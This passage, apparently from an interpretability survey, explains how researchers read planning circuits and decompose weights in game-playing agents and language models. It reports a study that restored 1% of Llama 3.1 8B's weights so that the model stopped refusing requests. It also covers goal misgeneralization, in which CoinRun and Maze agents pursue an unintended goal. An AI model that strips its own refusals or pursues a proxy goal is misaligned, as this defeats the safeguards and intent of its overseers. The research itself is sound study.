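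The labels fit some groups better than others. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 when the prediction used only the objects' current positions. It was 0.51 for agent-movement channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels, so the division between the last two groups is less sharp than it appears in the table. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds, because their simple model can't represent plans that the network evaluated and then discarded.

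### How the kernels build a path

The observation first passes through an encoder, which consists of two convolutional layers with 4 × 4 kernels. The 3 × 3 kernels of the ConvLSTM layers then process the result. Because there is no nonlinear function between these steps, one can multiply their kernels together. For example, if the first kernel computes y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = x₂ + 2x₃, and the second computes y₁ + 3y₂, the result is

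x₁ + 2x₂ + 3(x₂ + 2x₃) = x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃

so a single kernel with weights (1, 5, 6) does the work of both. For the Sokoban network, this yields kernels of 9 × 9 squares that act directly on the colours of the picture. Many of them are easy to read. The kernel for a box-right channel responds to a box and activates squares to its right, and it responds to a target and activates squares to its left. These are the two ends of a route along which the agent could push a box rightwards onto a target.

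The rest of the network is nonlinear. Each ConvLSTM layer computes four weighted sums at every square and passes them through curves that limit their size. The results are called gates, and they set a memory value c and an output h:

c = f × c_old + i × j, h = o × tanh(c)

The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1. Replacing c_old with its average lowered performance by 21%, and doing the same to f lowered it by 3%. When the researchers replaced i, j or o with its average, the network solved no levels. They therefore concentrated on these three gates and on h, which also carries information from earlier ticks, but this leaves out the sizeable effect of c_old.

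Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the kernels that connect one path channel to another. Some extend a route one square in the direction of the push, and others extend it one square backwards from the target. Weaker kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Because the straight kernels are stronger, a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

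Targets, boxes and walls stop a route by contributing negative values. The same kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values along it, which weakens a route that leads into a wall. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so only the strongest remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

### A path on a small board

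The following room is hypothetical, with walls all around it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Player | | | |
| **Row 2** | | Box | | |
| **Row 3** | | | Wall | Wall |
| **Row 4** | | | | Target |

The player can solve the level by pushing the box down twice and then right twice. Pushing it right first leads to a dead end. With one channel per direction and the side branches left out, the network would work roughly as follows.

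1. The box activates both box-down and box-right at its own square, row 2, column 2. The target activates box-right at row 4, column 3, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target.
2. The extension kernels add one square to each segment. Box-down reaches row 3, column 2, and the upper box-right segment reaches row 2, column 3. The lower box-right segment grows backwards to row 4, column 2, where it meets the route coming down from the box.
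3. The upper box-right segment reaches column 4 and runs into the outer wall. The wall contributes a negative value, which spreads back towards the box. The downward route also ends at a wall, but it has joined the segment from the target, and a turn kernel passes activation from that segment back up the route.
4. Box-down is now slightly stronger than box-right at the box's square, say 0.6 against 0.5. If each channel gains half of its lead over the other at every tick, or loses half of its deficit, the values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15.

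To turn the plan into an action, a kernel copies box-down into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square because the player has to stand above the box to push it down. The agent-movement channels extend this route back to the player's square, where agent-right becomes active. The local next-action channel for "right" picks up the activation at that square, the pooled channel spreads it over the whole board, and the last layers convert it into a high probability of moving right. The agent steps right because of a box it will push down and a target three rows below. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions and cancels the part of the plan that the agent has carried out.

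Taufeeque and colleagues liken the activations in the path channels to a value function, because the activations determine which route wins. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the looser phrase "sort of a value function", which is more accurate. In one experiment, they started the network with two partly completed routes for the same box, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The longer route won, although the training reward penalises every extra step. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the shorter one won. The network seems to favour the route that connects first, which is normally the shorter one because each application of a kernel adds one square.

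### Do the path channels control the agent?

Taufeeque and colleagues reset groups of channels to find out where the network stores its plan between time steps. They replaced each group's activations with those the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also reset 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

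The path channels therefore hold most of the plan that the network carries forward. This test removes only information from earlier time steps, so the 10.5% figure does not mean that the other channels are unimportant. The network needs the next-action channels for every move, but it can recompute them from the path channels.

In another test, the researchers changed activations according to the channel labels to make the agent take a different action. They counted a success if they could redirect the agent to any of the alternative actions. The last two rows give the results for the 2024 study's probes.

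| What the researchers used to redirect the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highly partly because they are close to the output. The box-movement channels are a better test of the account, and they scored about as well as the box probe. The agent-movement channels scored much better than the agent probe, though their score is still modest. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, but their test also included cases where it was.

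The probe scores are also best-case figures. The box probe's success rate averaged 49.3% over all the directions the researchers tried, and the agent probe's averaged 7.1%. Some of these failures may reflect sensible play, since the agent tended to resist pushes that would have left a box stuck. The 2024 study used hard levels, while the 2025 study used medium ones by default, so small differences between the channel and probe scores mean little.

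To test pruning, the researchers used moments from 512 levels in which part of a plan lost more than half of its activation next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure could be because short-term channels also become negative when another direction wins. The evidence for winner-takes-all is more limited. On a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers zeroed the kernels between box-down and box-right.

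### Stretching the plan to larger boards

The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the last layers accept only boards of 10 × 10 squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those last layers, which have about 800,000 weights, with a probe of 135 weights that predicts the next action. The probe agreed with the original layers on 77.9% of moves. With it, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions. The agent also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however long it waited.

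The cause was visible in the path channels, where activations weakened as a route grew, until the route could no longer extend. The researchers multiplied all the kernels that update the hidden state h by 1.2. The agent then solved zigzags of up to 25 × 25 squares and a 40 × 40 level in which it had to abandon a false route.

Multiplying the kernels by a larger factor, 1.4, made the plan get stuck in a loop on the 40 × 40 level and changed the activations elsewhere chaotically. Rough arithmetic suggests why the range of useful factors is narrow. If each extension preserves 80% of the activation, 0.1% remains after 30 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations grow until the curves in the gates limit them. A negative value at a wall may then no longer be enough to erase a false route.

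The researchers repaired the failure without further training, which is good evidence that they understood it. It is weaker evidence for the role of the extension kernels in particular, because they applied the factor to every kernel that updates h, and scaling only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well. Either other channels help to sustain a plan, or scaling one group upsets its balance with the rest. A more specific test would be to weaken only the kernels that extend pushes to the right and check whether routes in the other directions keep their length.

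### The same mechanism in other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random weights and labelled their channels automatically. A channel counted as a box-right channel, for example, if its activations predicted pushes to the right well enough. On the original network, this method agreed only moderately with hand-assigned labels (an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels). In each new network, it found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. All four had similar kernels for extending a route in a straight line, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern.

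In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared within the first 19 million time steps, less than 1% of training. Individual channels in the Heist agent changed roles between snapshots, so it is encouraging that this mechanism recurs across networks, though in different channels. However, all five networks have the same design and learned the same game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without a memory, but its weights may implement the plan differently.

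### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels sometimes matter, particularly on difficult levels. The agent saves steps by leaving one box to work on another, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. They also don't know why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares instead of in every direction. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change which route wins, even when the best solution stays the same.

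The clear patterns for extending a route are averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues displayed the individual kernels that connect box-down channels, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The kernels without it may have other functions that the averages hide.

### Why these weights were readable

Several features of the game and the network made this analysis possible. Each square of the board is one pixel with a fixed colour, so a weight on brown three squares to the left corresponds to a box in that position. By contrast, a saw in CoinRun covers many pixels and appears against varied backgrounds. The Sokoban encoder is also linear, so the researchers could multiply its layers together exactly. Beyond the encoder, every channel keeps the layout of the board, shifted by at most two squares, so they could compare activations with future moves square by square.

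Sokoban's rules are local and are the same on every square. A push moves a box by one square, which a 3 × 3 kernel can represent, and the network uses the same kernels at every tick. A few kernels can therefore describe a route of any length. If each layer had its own kernels instead, a researcher might have to work out each step of the plan separately.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret the network from its weights alone. They had to run it and watch its activations to learn that a channel marks pushes to the right before they could interpret the kernels leading into and out of that channel. With 96 channels, they could do this by hand.

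AI systems can already do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The teams had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' study into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 75.8% of them on average. They did best at finding information with probes and had more trouble changing the network's plans. They did not discover that plans grow from both ends, the pattern that the extension kernels produce.

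## Can weights be divided according to what they make the agent do?

A researcher can reward an agent for a new behaviour and see which weights change, rather than label channels by hand as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban. In 2025, a participant in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme tried this with a Craftax agent. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that used a buffer of past observations, each a list of numbers. It had trained with PPO for 1 billion time steps.

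### Transplanting a new behaviour

The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with one of 12 new rewards. One copy earned reward only for killing cows, another only for making torches, another only for placing stone on lava. The training heavily penalized changes to the weights, to keep most of them nearly the same. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough for the original agent to earn about as much of the new reward as the retrained copy, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

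So few weights can hardly contain everything the new behaviour requires. To make a torch, the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table, and it can't mine coal without a pickaxe. The original agent had already learned to do these things, because Craftax rewards each of them the first time the agent does it. The copied weights probably make the agent use its old skills more often.

The weights that changed most when the agent was trained to hunt zombies overlapped considerably with those that changed most when it was trained to hunt skeletons, which takes similar skills. When the researcher repeated the training for one reward with five random seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas five random selections of weights would have almost none in common. Random selection is a weak baseline, because all five runs started from the same network and some weights may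 change a lot under any new reward. The overlap between two unrelated rewards would be a better baseline.

Before examining the weights, the researcher looked for goals in the activations. Linear probes predicted which achievement the agent would complete next, which item it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with. These probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

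The researcher concluded that the agent does not represent these goals linearly. The test was unlikely to produce any other result, because the map and the inventory often make the agent's next step obvious. It would be more informative to compare the probes only on frames where the next step is unclear from the raw observation, such as when a cow and a tree are equally close.

### Reflexes or a goal that can be redirected?

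The researcher thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, not a general goal that someone could redirect to any new target. One piece of evidence is that the agent mostly pursued both rewards when the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards together, averaging any weights the two sets shared. If the network stored its current goal in a single place, the two sets would probably have interfered with each other.

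The evidence that the agent doesn't plan is weaker. Bush and colleagues found planning in a Sokoban agent by following its planned routes across the board and changing them. Nobody has run a comparable test on this Craftax agent. Strengthening a reflex for mining coal could also look much the same as making coal more attractive to a planner. The researcher calls the weight results inconclusive on whether the agent plans.

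The weights that can install a new behaviour may also not be the ones that produced the old behaviour. In the worked example, the agent's score for jumping was 2 × (saw near) + 0.5 × (coin ahead) − 1. Suppose a researcher rewards the agent for jumping at coins, and training raises the coin's weight from 0.5 to 3. The probability of a jump at a lone coin then rises from 0.38 to 0.88. Copying that one weight into the original agent installs the whole new behaviour, but the original agent jumped mainly because of the saw, whose weight never changed. Training could instead have raised the constant from −1 to 1.5, which gives the same 0.88 at a lone coin even though the constant doesn't depend on whether a coin is present.

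A further experiment would be to disable the cow-hunting weights in the original agent, which already kills some cows, and check whether it kills fewer while still mining and crafting normally. The weight edits in the CoinRun study were of this kind. Another experiment could repeat the retraining while allowing only 50,000 randomly chosen weights to change. If the agent learns to hunt cows just as well, the location of the most-changed weights is weak evidence of where the network handles cows.

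### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on a single trained network and needs no new reward. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parts,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and looks for a sum in which the network needs as few parts as possible for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three conditions. The parts must add up to the original weights, few of them should be necessary for each input, and each part should be simple.

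Consider a layer with two inputs, which are 1 if there is a saw or a coin and 0 otherwise. It doubles the saw signal and passes on the coin signal unchanged, so its weights are

W = [2 0; 0 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. One can split W by object:

[2 0; 0 1] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

or along the diagonals, with one part that responds to the sum of the two inputs and one that responds to their difference:

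[2 0; 0 1] = [1 1; 0.5 0.5] + [1 −1; −0.5 0.5]

Both sums are correct. If there is only a saw, the first split needs only its first part, which outputs (2, 0). In the second split, the parts output (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which give the right output only when added together.

| In the frame | Parts needed, split by object | Parts needed, split along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only | 1 | 2 |
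| Coin only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows that the better split depends on how often the objects appear together. If 70% of frames contain both objects and 30% contain one, the split by object needs an average of 1.7 parts per frame, while the diagonal split needs 1.3. A decomposition therefore separates a saw from a coin only if they appear apart often enough. Similarly, training in CoinRun could not separate the effects of the coin and the end wall because they appeared together.

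Without a simplicity condition, W could be left whole, and every frame would need just one part. The usual measure of simplicity is rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single pattern from its input and writes a single pattern to its output. Both splits above use rank-one parts, while W itself has rank two. Unlike the eigenfilters of a bilinear layer, the parts need not be at right angles to one another, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

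### Choosing parts by gradients

Braun and colleagues' attribution-based method starts with parts that are each as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It runs the network with only the k parts that have the highest estimates and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Penalties also keep the sum of the parts close to the original weights and lower the rank of each part.

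They tested the method on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden activations and then reconstructs them. Each input has its own column of weights, so the correct decomposition has five parts. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition can find at most two, but this method found all five. The parts pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the original columns but were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten hidden activations, they were about 6% too short.

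In a harder case, a network computes 100 functions with only 50 hidden units, so each unit must contribute to several functions. The method found a part for each function. Removing half of the parts, but none of those for the active inputs, usually changed the output little. However, some parts also partly computed a second function, and these mixed parts were more common in a network with its hidden units spread over two layers.

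The method has serious practical problems. Storing 100 parts takes about 100 times as much memory as storing the network. The researcher must choose k in advance, and a poor choice produces wrong parts. Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing something, as they do with saliency maps.

### Choosing parts by removing them at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) deals with all three faults. Each part has rank one and belongs to a single layer, which makes the parts much smaller. Instead of fixing k, the method trains a tiny network for each part to predict that part's importance g, from 0 to 1, for the current input. It then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays intact, while a part with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training keeps the output close to the original network's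 while pushing every g towards zero.

In a frame with only a saw, the part for coins can have g = 0, because it outputs nothing there however much it is shrunk. Both parts of the diagonal split output something in that frame. Multiplying the second part by r changes the layer's output from (2, 0) to (1 + r, 0.5 − 0.5r), which is correct only if r is 1. Random shrinking therefore shows that both diagonal parts matter.

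On the networks with five and 40 inputs, the lengths of the parts were now within about 1% of the correct values. The stochastic method also worked on a three-layer version of the network that computes more functions than it has units. The attribution-based method had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

On the one-layer version, the two methods disagreed about the weights that carry the hidden units' results to the output. The attribution-based method had split them into 100 parts, roughly one per function, while the stochastic method found a single block that the network uses for every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier answer was wrong because k was poorly chosen. This is a concern for larger networks, because the wrong answer had looked reasonable even on a network simple enough to check.

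The stochastic method also needs tuning. If the penalty on importance is too weak, a single input needs many parts. If it is too strong, the method breaks the shared output block into about 100 spurious parts. The results for the deeper networks varied with the random seed. Since each part has rank one and covers one layer, someone must also work out which parts belong together, which is easy only when the answer is known.

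In a forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a reader questioned whether the toy networks compute in the way the method assumes. The reader also pointed out that the toy networks' input and output layers are fixed, so training can't influence how signals interfere, whereas in real networks it can. These are good reasons not to treat success on the toy networks as evidence about a trained game-playing agent.

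### Choosing parts with an adversary

Random removal can miss harmful combinations. For example, if two parts push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing only one does harm even though removing both does not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that searches for the combination of removals that most damages the output. The adversary can shrink each part only as far as its predicted importance allows. Training then adjusts the parts and the importance predictions to limit the damage.

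The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that has a separate part for every input, each reproducing the correct output for that input alone, plus one leftover part to make the weights add up. Each input would need only one part, but the parts would be a lookup table and would reveal nothing about how the network works. The adversary detects this by switching on parts made for other inputs, which should not disrupt the output if those parts are irrelevant.

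Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the weights that turn words into activations and activations back into words. They split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 parts, or about 2%, at each position in a text. Many parts had clear roles, and the researchers changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one part by hand.

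The next table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of the model's original training that was complete when it predicted as well as the parts do.

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

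The 205 parts therefore account for much of what the model does but leave out most of what it learned late in training. They also aren't robust to an adversary. A search for a harmful combination of the supposedly unimportant parts produced a divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of these parts still have large effects. Bushnaq and colleagues think perfect robustness is too much to require, since an adversary can add up tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

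A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about. One commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for a full explanation of this kind, and the results so far are consistent with both views.

### Tying parts to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) connects weights to the activations they work on. The method trains a set of rank-one weight parts alongside a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. Each part is paired with one feature and is switched on exactly when that feature is active. The features are trained to rebuild the activations, and the parts are trained to reproduce the output of the chosen weight matrix. The learning signal comes from that matrix, so it doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

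Cao and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial one on one weight matrix from each of three language models, the largest with about 8 billion weights. To test whether each part had a consistent meaning, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activate the part and one that activates a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, the judging model succeeded 62% of the time with parts from their method and 20% with parts from the adversarial method, which is no better than guessing. Parts from their method also overlapped much less in the text positions where they were active (0.03 compared with 0.44).

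Cao and colleagues dropped some of the original aims. Their training objective doesn't require the parts to add up to the model's weights, and it doesn't test whether inactive parts can be removed in any combination. They tried the adversarial method's objectives but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. The parts may therefore describe what a matrix does on ordinary inputs without dividing up the weights themselves.

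Pairing features with parts of the weights would still be attractive for a game-playing agent. If a feature is active when an enemy is on the left, the weight part tied to it would suggest both which object influenced the agent's decision and which weights were involved.

### Tracing a difference between two networks

The Craftax researcher ranked weights by how much they changed, but a large change can have little effect. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking from the effect instead. Each component gets a score s, and each training step draws a random budget k, the number of components to keep. The method keeps a fraction

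α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + c)))

of each component and replaces the rest with an alternative. It chooses the constant c so that the fractions add up to k. With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives fractions of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Raising the budget raises every fraction, so the sets of kept components are nested like Russian dolls, and a single ranking serves every budget.

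On a benchmark for finding the activations and connections behind a language model's answers, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora and colleagues also applied it to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, using versions from before and after it was trained to be an assistant. They used reinforcement learning to find which weights to restore to their earlier values so that the assistant would stop refusing requests. Restoring 1% of the weights was enough, and the model kept its other abilities.

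Restoring weights shows that a behaviour does not survive without certain changes, whereas the Craftax transplant shows that a few changes are enough to install one. But 1% of 8 billion weights is 80 million, and a search with so many to choose from may find a combination that disrupts refusals without containing the mechanism behind them. Copying only those 80 million changes into the earlier model would test this. If that model then begins to refuse requests, the selected weights are both necessary and sufficient for the difference.

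Either result would explain only what the later training changed. In the Craftax agent, the method could identify the smallest set of changes that turns the original into a cow hunter, but not how the original learned to find cows. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying parameter decomposition to such changes as well, and Cao and colleagues leave a similar idea to future work.

### Has anyone tried this on a game-playing agent?

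As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have used parameter decomposition or Matryoshka attribution on a game-playing agent. Bushnaq and colleagues name vision models, models that combine several kinds of input, and biological models as possible next subjects, but not agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Two recent studies come close to doing this. The first, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), measures how complex the solution in an agent's weights is as the agent trains in a simple gridworld. The measure rises in steps as the agent's play suddenly improves. It gives one number for the whole network, so it can show when the agent learned something but not which weights are responsible.

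In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models are given only the weights of small game-playing networks and asked to work out what the networks do. The games use a 10 × 10 grid with separate inputs for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. A few lines of code can map the size of these weights, and the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game stand out on the map. The study concludes that interpreting the weights mostly means interpreting this first layer.

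The later layers are harder to interpret. In Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "no-op" action. Because this action has the lowest constant in its score, a language model wrongly concluded that the agent avoids it and collects moles by stepping on them. A low constant only means that the rest of the network must add more to the action's score for the agent to choose it, which may well happen whenever the agent reaches a mole.

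### What a test would need

A sensible starting point is a network small enough to inspect completely. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) uses Atari agents trained with PPO. Each agent's network takes the console's 128 bytes of memory as input and has two hidden layers of 64 units, for a total of 13,440 weights, not counting biases. An experimenter can change a byte that holds an enemy's position and check whether the parts the method identifies as important are the ones that respond.

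For agents that play from pictures, the importance of a part in a convolutional layer should depend on both the frame and the position within it. A part that handles saws would then matter only where there is a saw. The adversarial method already makes separate predictions for each position in a text, so this is a modest extension. In the fourth layer of the 2020 CoinRun agent, each patch has 800 inputs and the layer has 32 outputs, so a rank-one part takes only 832 numbers and size should not be an obstacle.

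The network with some parts removed should give the same action probabilities as the original. If training also requires it to match the value estimate, the method will keep parts that have no effect on what the agent does. The researchers should also test the reduced network on whole levels, since small errors can lead the agent into situations missing from the recorded frames.

The 2020 CoinRun agent is a hard test case because editing out its saw group left it only partly blind to saws. A parameter decomposition covering all the layers might find the network's other ways of detecting them. If it does, removing every part that matters when the agent encounters a saw should bring its rate of failures on saws in new levels close to the rate for invisible saws, without changing other failures. Removing equally large parts chosen at random should not have this effect.

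The Sokoban agent would allow a different check, because Taufeeque and colleagues have already identified the kernels that extend a push in each direction. A good decomposition should recover those kernels without using their labels. It should also explain some of the many kernels that did not fit the pattern.

Researchers should repeat the decomposition with several random seeds and several mixes of frames for any agent. If the part for coins becomes a part for coins and walls when more of the frames show the two together, the division depends on the choice of frames as much as on the agent's weights.

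## Why are procedurally generated games used as the test?

Procedurally generated games build their levels from rules, which an experimenter can change to make one object appear without another. If every frame with a coin also shows the end wall, no method that relies on those frames can separate the coin's effect on the agent from the wall's. Most researchers use Procgen, the benchmark that includes CoinRun, Maze and Heist.

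### Sixteen games with an endless supply of levels

Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen from 16 games that share one picture size and one set of 15 actions, so a researcher can use the same network design and training program for every game. A program decides each level's layout and artwork, and where and when things appear. It starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains for the original CoinRun. A researcher can therefore train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on others. In the standard test of generalization, the agent trains on 500 levels and is then tested on new levels drawn from the full range.

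Separating training levels from test levels matters because agents memorise the levels they train on. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents with few training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, the researchers presented the levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the order was shuffled.

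Memorising levels also makes an agent's decisions harder to trace. An agent that has seen a level thousands of times may jump because a certain patch of background has scrolled into view. Attributing the jump to the background would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the agent jumps in other levels. An agent trained on thousands of levels does better by responding to the saw it has to jump over.

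A generator also makes it easy to change one thing at a time. Researchers who moved tunnels and enemies in Atari games needed a rewritten version of those games, whereas a Procgen experimenter can build a level from its seed and then move the coin without changing anything else. It is safer to move the coin after the level is finished, because if the generator draws the coin's position from the same stream of random numbers as the platforms, one extra draw may rearrange everything that comes after it.

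Having many levels also makes it easier to study rare events. The 2020 CoinRun agent hit a saw in 0.37% of levels, or 37 out of 10,000. A sample of 50 levels would most likely include no collisions. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, so collecting enough levels rarely slows the research.

### Does variety make a network readable?

The 2020 CoinRun team suspected that random levels help readable features form, as well as preventing memorisation. Under their diversity hypothesis, readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. They argued for the "only if" half on the grounds that nothing pushes a network towards general features when it can succeed by memorising. They expected the "if" half to hold often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

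CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the team found readable object detectors in the third layer. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour combinations. Its rules are few and fixed, and the later layers held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. These results fit the hypothesis, but the team formed it after seeing them.

To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. Each value in the table is an average over the two networks, and values in the last column are also averaged over the two raters.

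| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.84% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.69% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.56% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.43% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.53% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.47% | 99.3% | 84% |

Generalization and readability both rise with the number of training levels, but not always together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents got better at new levels while the readability ratings stayed low. The ratings were also noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 52.5% and the other gave 8.75%. Without the 52.5% score, the average for 100 levels would be 9%.

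The team admitted several flaws. A rater could partly guess how many levels a network was trained on, because a network that has memorised its levels produces a smoothly rising value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. They called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The scoring may also have counted clear, correct attributions as uninterpretable. A feature lost marks if its attributions did not make sense, and the team gave attributions to background objects as an example. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels may use the background to tell how far it has come, in which case those attributions would be correct. The ratings may therefore partly measure whether the agent uses the objects a person would use, which is close to measuring generalization a second time.

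No direct test of the hypothesis appears to have followed by December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from language models. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that models trained on less varied sentences settled on memorising examples, while those trained on more varied sentences settled on general grammatical rules. With intermediate variety, training was unstable. This supports the claim that variety leads to general rules, but it does not show whether a person can read those rules in the network. The Heist agent is a possible counterexample to the "if" half of the hypothesis, since it trained on unlimited levels and its later layers did not yield a clear channel for each key.

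A better test would replace the ratings with weight edits. Researchers could label each network's features, remove them one at a time and record which failures become more common, as the 2020 team did for saws. They would test a network that has memorised 100 levels on those same levels. If removing a "background" feature made the agent mistime its jumps there, that feature would count as understood.

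### When the generator ties two things together

Random levels vary only in the ways their generator allows. CoinRun's generator moves platforms, saws and enemies but always puts the coin at the far right. In training, an agent therefore earns the same reward whether it learns to go to the coin or to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues showed that agents learn the unintended goal. They trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and chasms, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. This is goal misgeneralization. Unlike in an ordinary failure to generalize, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. The problem became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained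 with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

The same thing happened in Maze, where an agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the cheese anywhere in a top-right region that was larger for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but location kept influencing them until the region was quite large.

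*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which levels can separate two goals. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the unintended goal is not also best for the intended one, and non-distinguishing if no such policy exists. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, because the agent has to reach the end to achieve either goal.

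They also proved that including a few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If α is at most ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible return may produce this agent.

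In their experiments, the share of distinguishing levels needed with ordinary training depended on the game. It was about 10% when the unintended goal was a corner of the maze, but 1% was enough when the goal was a dish that usually lay under the cheese. It is therefore risky to assume that CoinRun's 2% applies to other games, or that a few unusual levels in training have taught an agent to tell two objects apart.

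### Explaining the CoinRun failure

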